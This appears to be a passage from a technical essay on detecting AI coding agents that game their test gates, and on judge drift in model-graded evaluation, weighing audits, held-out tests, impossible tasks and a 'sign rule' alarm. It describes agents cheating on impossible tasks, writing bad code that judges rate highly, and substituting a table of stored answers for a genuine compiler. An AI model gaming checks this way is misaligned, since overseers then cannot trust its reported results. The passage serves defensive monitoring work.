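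Random, blind audits are the best protection against a biased choice of outputs and against auditors who expect the new version to be better. They also take the most labor of any remedy. Detecting a fall from 80% to 68% takes about 210 audits per period, or 105 hours at half an hour each. Auditors' standards can drift too, which the team can check by mixing old outputs into each round.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the same idea to model judges. The current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled items. The product can't affect those items, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. If they move before a quality alarm or shortly after it, Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge. In tests on ratings of model answers, the rule detected a new judge version in all 60 runs and correctly attributed the effect of a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120.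 The monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score everything.

Rescoring the fixed items won't detect an updated agent that has learned to write bad code the judge rates highly, because the judge's scores on those old items won't change. The team still needs fresh human labels.

Held-out tests that differ in kind from the gate's tests can catch faults that both sets would otherwise miss. If the gate tests features one at a time, the held-out tests could combine features, give the program invalid input, or call a library from someone else's application. Thinking of a missing kind of test takes more skill than writing more of the kind the gate already has. Writing tests without looking at the code helps, but in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, such tests still missed three-quarters of the faults.

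A few impossible tasks can expose an agent that has gamed its gate from the start. An honest agent should pass none of them, so the team needs no earlier period for comparison. The tasks cost little to run. If an agent cheats on 10% of such tasks, a set of 20 has an 88% chance of catching it at least once. But if it passes none of the 20, its true rate could still be as high as 14%. An agent may also cheat more often when no honest solution exists than on ordinary work, so the result can show a willingness to cheat but can't be used to estimate how many passes are gamed in production. The team has to keep the outputs of these tasks out of its codebase.

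Disabling a component is a narrower check that shows whether the delivered code depends on the part the user asked for. In one run, Ma and colleagues switched off a library's resizing code and no tests failed. Each check takes only one more test run, but someone has to know which component should matter. A component that runs can still be wrong, and some are idle for good reason, such as a backup that starts only when the main system fails.

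Once a team has both measures, reporting the size of the gap as well as its change takes almost no extra work. The size reveals constant gaming and gates that were always too lenient, even when the pass rate is near 100%. METR found a clear 24-point gap, although the trend in that gap was unclear. But a large gap doesn't identify its cause, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a small one doesn't prove a program is correct, because it reflects only what the held-out tests check.

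All these measures become less useful once the pipeline selects on them. If a team rejects every update that lowers the held-out score, it will still accept updates that break things the held-out tests don't cover. After a year, the held-out score will overstate quality for the same reason the pass rate did. The same happens more slowly if engineers adjust the agent's prompt until the alarms stop. A team that wants to act on its reference measure therefore needs a second one that it uses rarely and never to choose between versions.

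### Whether the detector is worth running

The sign rule is useful because an alarm narrows the search to outputs that have recently begun to pass. If a pipeline already runs held-out tests, the rule needs only one more line of code. It would have caught one of the most extreme cases in SpecBench, where a search replaced a genuine compiler with a table of stored answers. False alarms are tolerable if they only lead to some reading. Suppose someone spends ten hours reading 20 new passes after each alarm. If only 13% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier calculation for rare gaming, the team spends about 77 hours for each real case it finds. That may be too much for a prototype but reasonable for software that handles payments. Systematic false alarms would add to those hours, although a fixed task set and a frozen gate prevent many of them.

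People who read run records need to be able to trust them. Liu found that 68% of 2,334 published run records listed the grader's actions as if the agent had taken them. In 58 of them, the agent had taken no action, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. An inspector could easily mistake such a run for one in which the agent had obtained the answers.

The rule misses a saturated gate and constant gaming, and a mature pipeline is likely to have at least the first. A manager who sees months without an alarm may cut the audits or let more code merge unreviewed, and would then be worse off than with no detector. Alarms can also mislead. Li notes that when a judge drifts, a team can roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real decline as the judge's fault.

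The sign rule also takes more work than it seems to when people measure quality by hand. Auditors who examine 100 passing outputs and find 20 false passes could read those 20 to see how each one got through, which would reveal gaming whether or not either measure had moved. The sign rule uses only whether the quality figure rose or fell. This objection is hard to answer for a team that audits by hand, and such a team should read its false passes every month. The objection has less force where held-out tests run automatically and nobody reads the code. There the sign rule is worth running to decide when someone should read it, as long as nobody treats the absence of a flag as a reason to stop checking.
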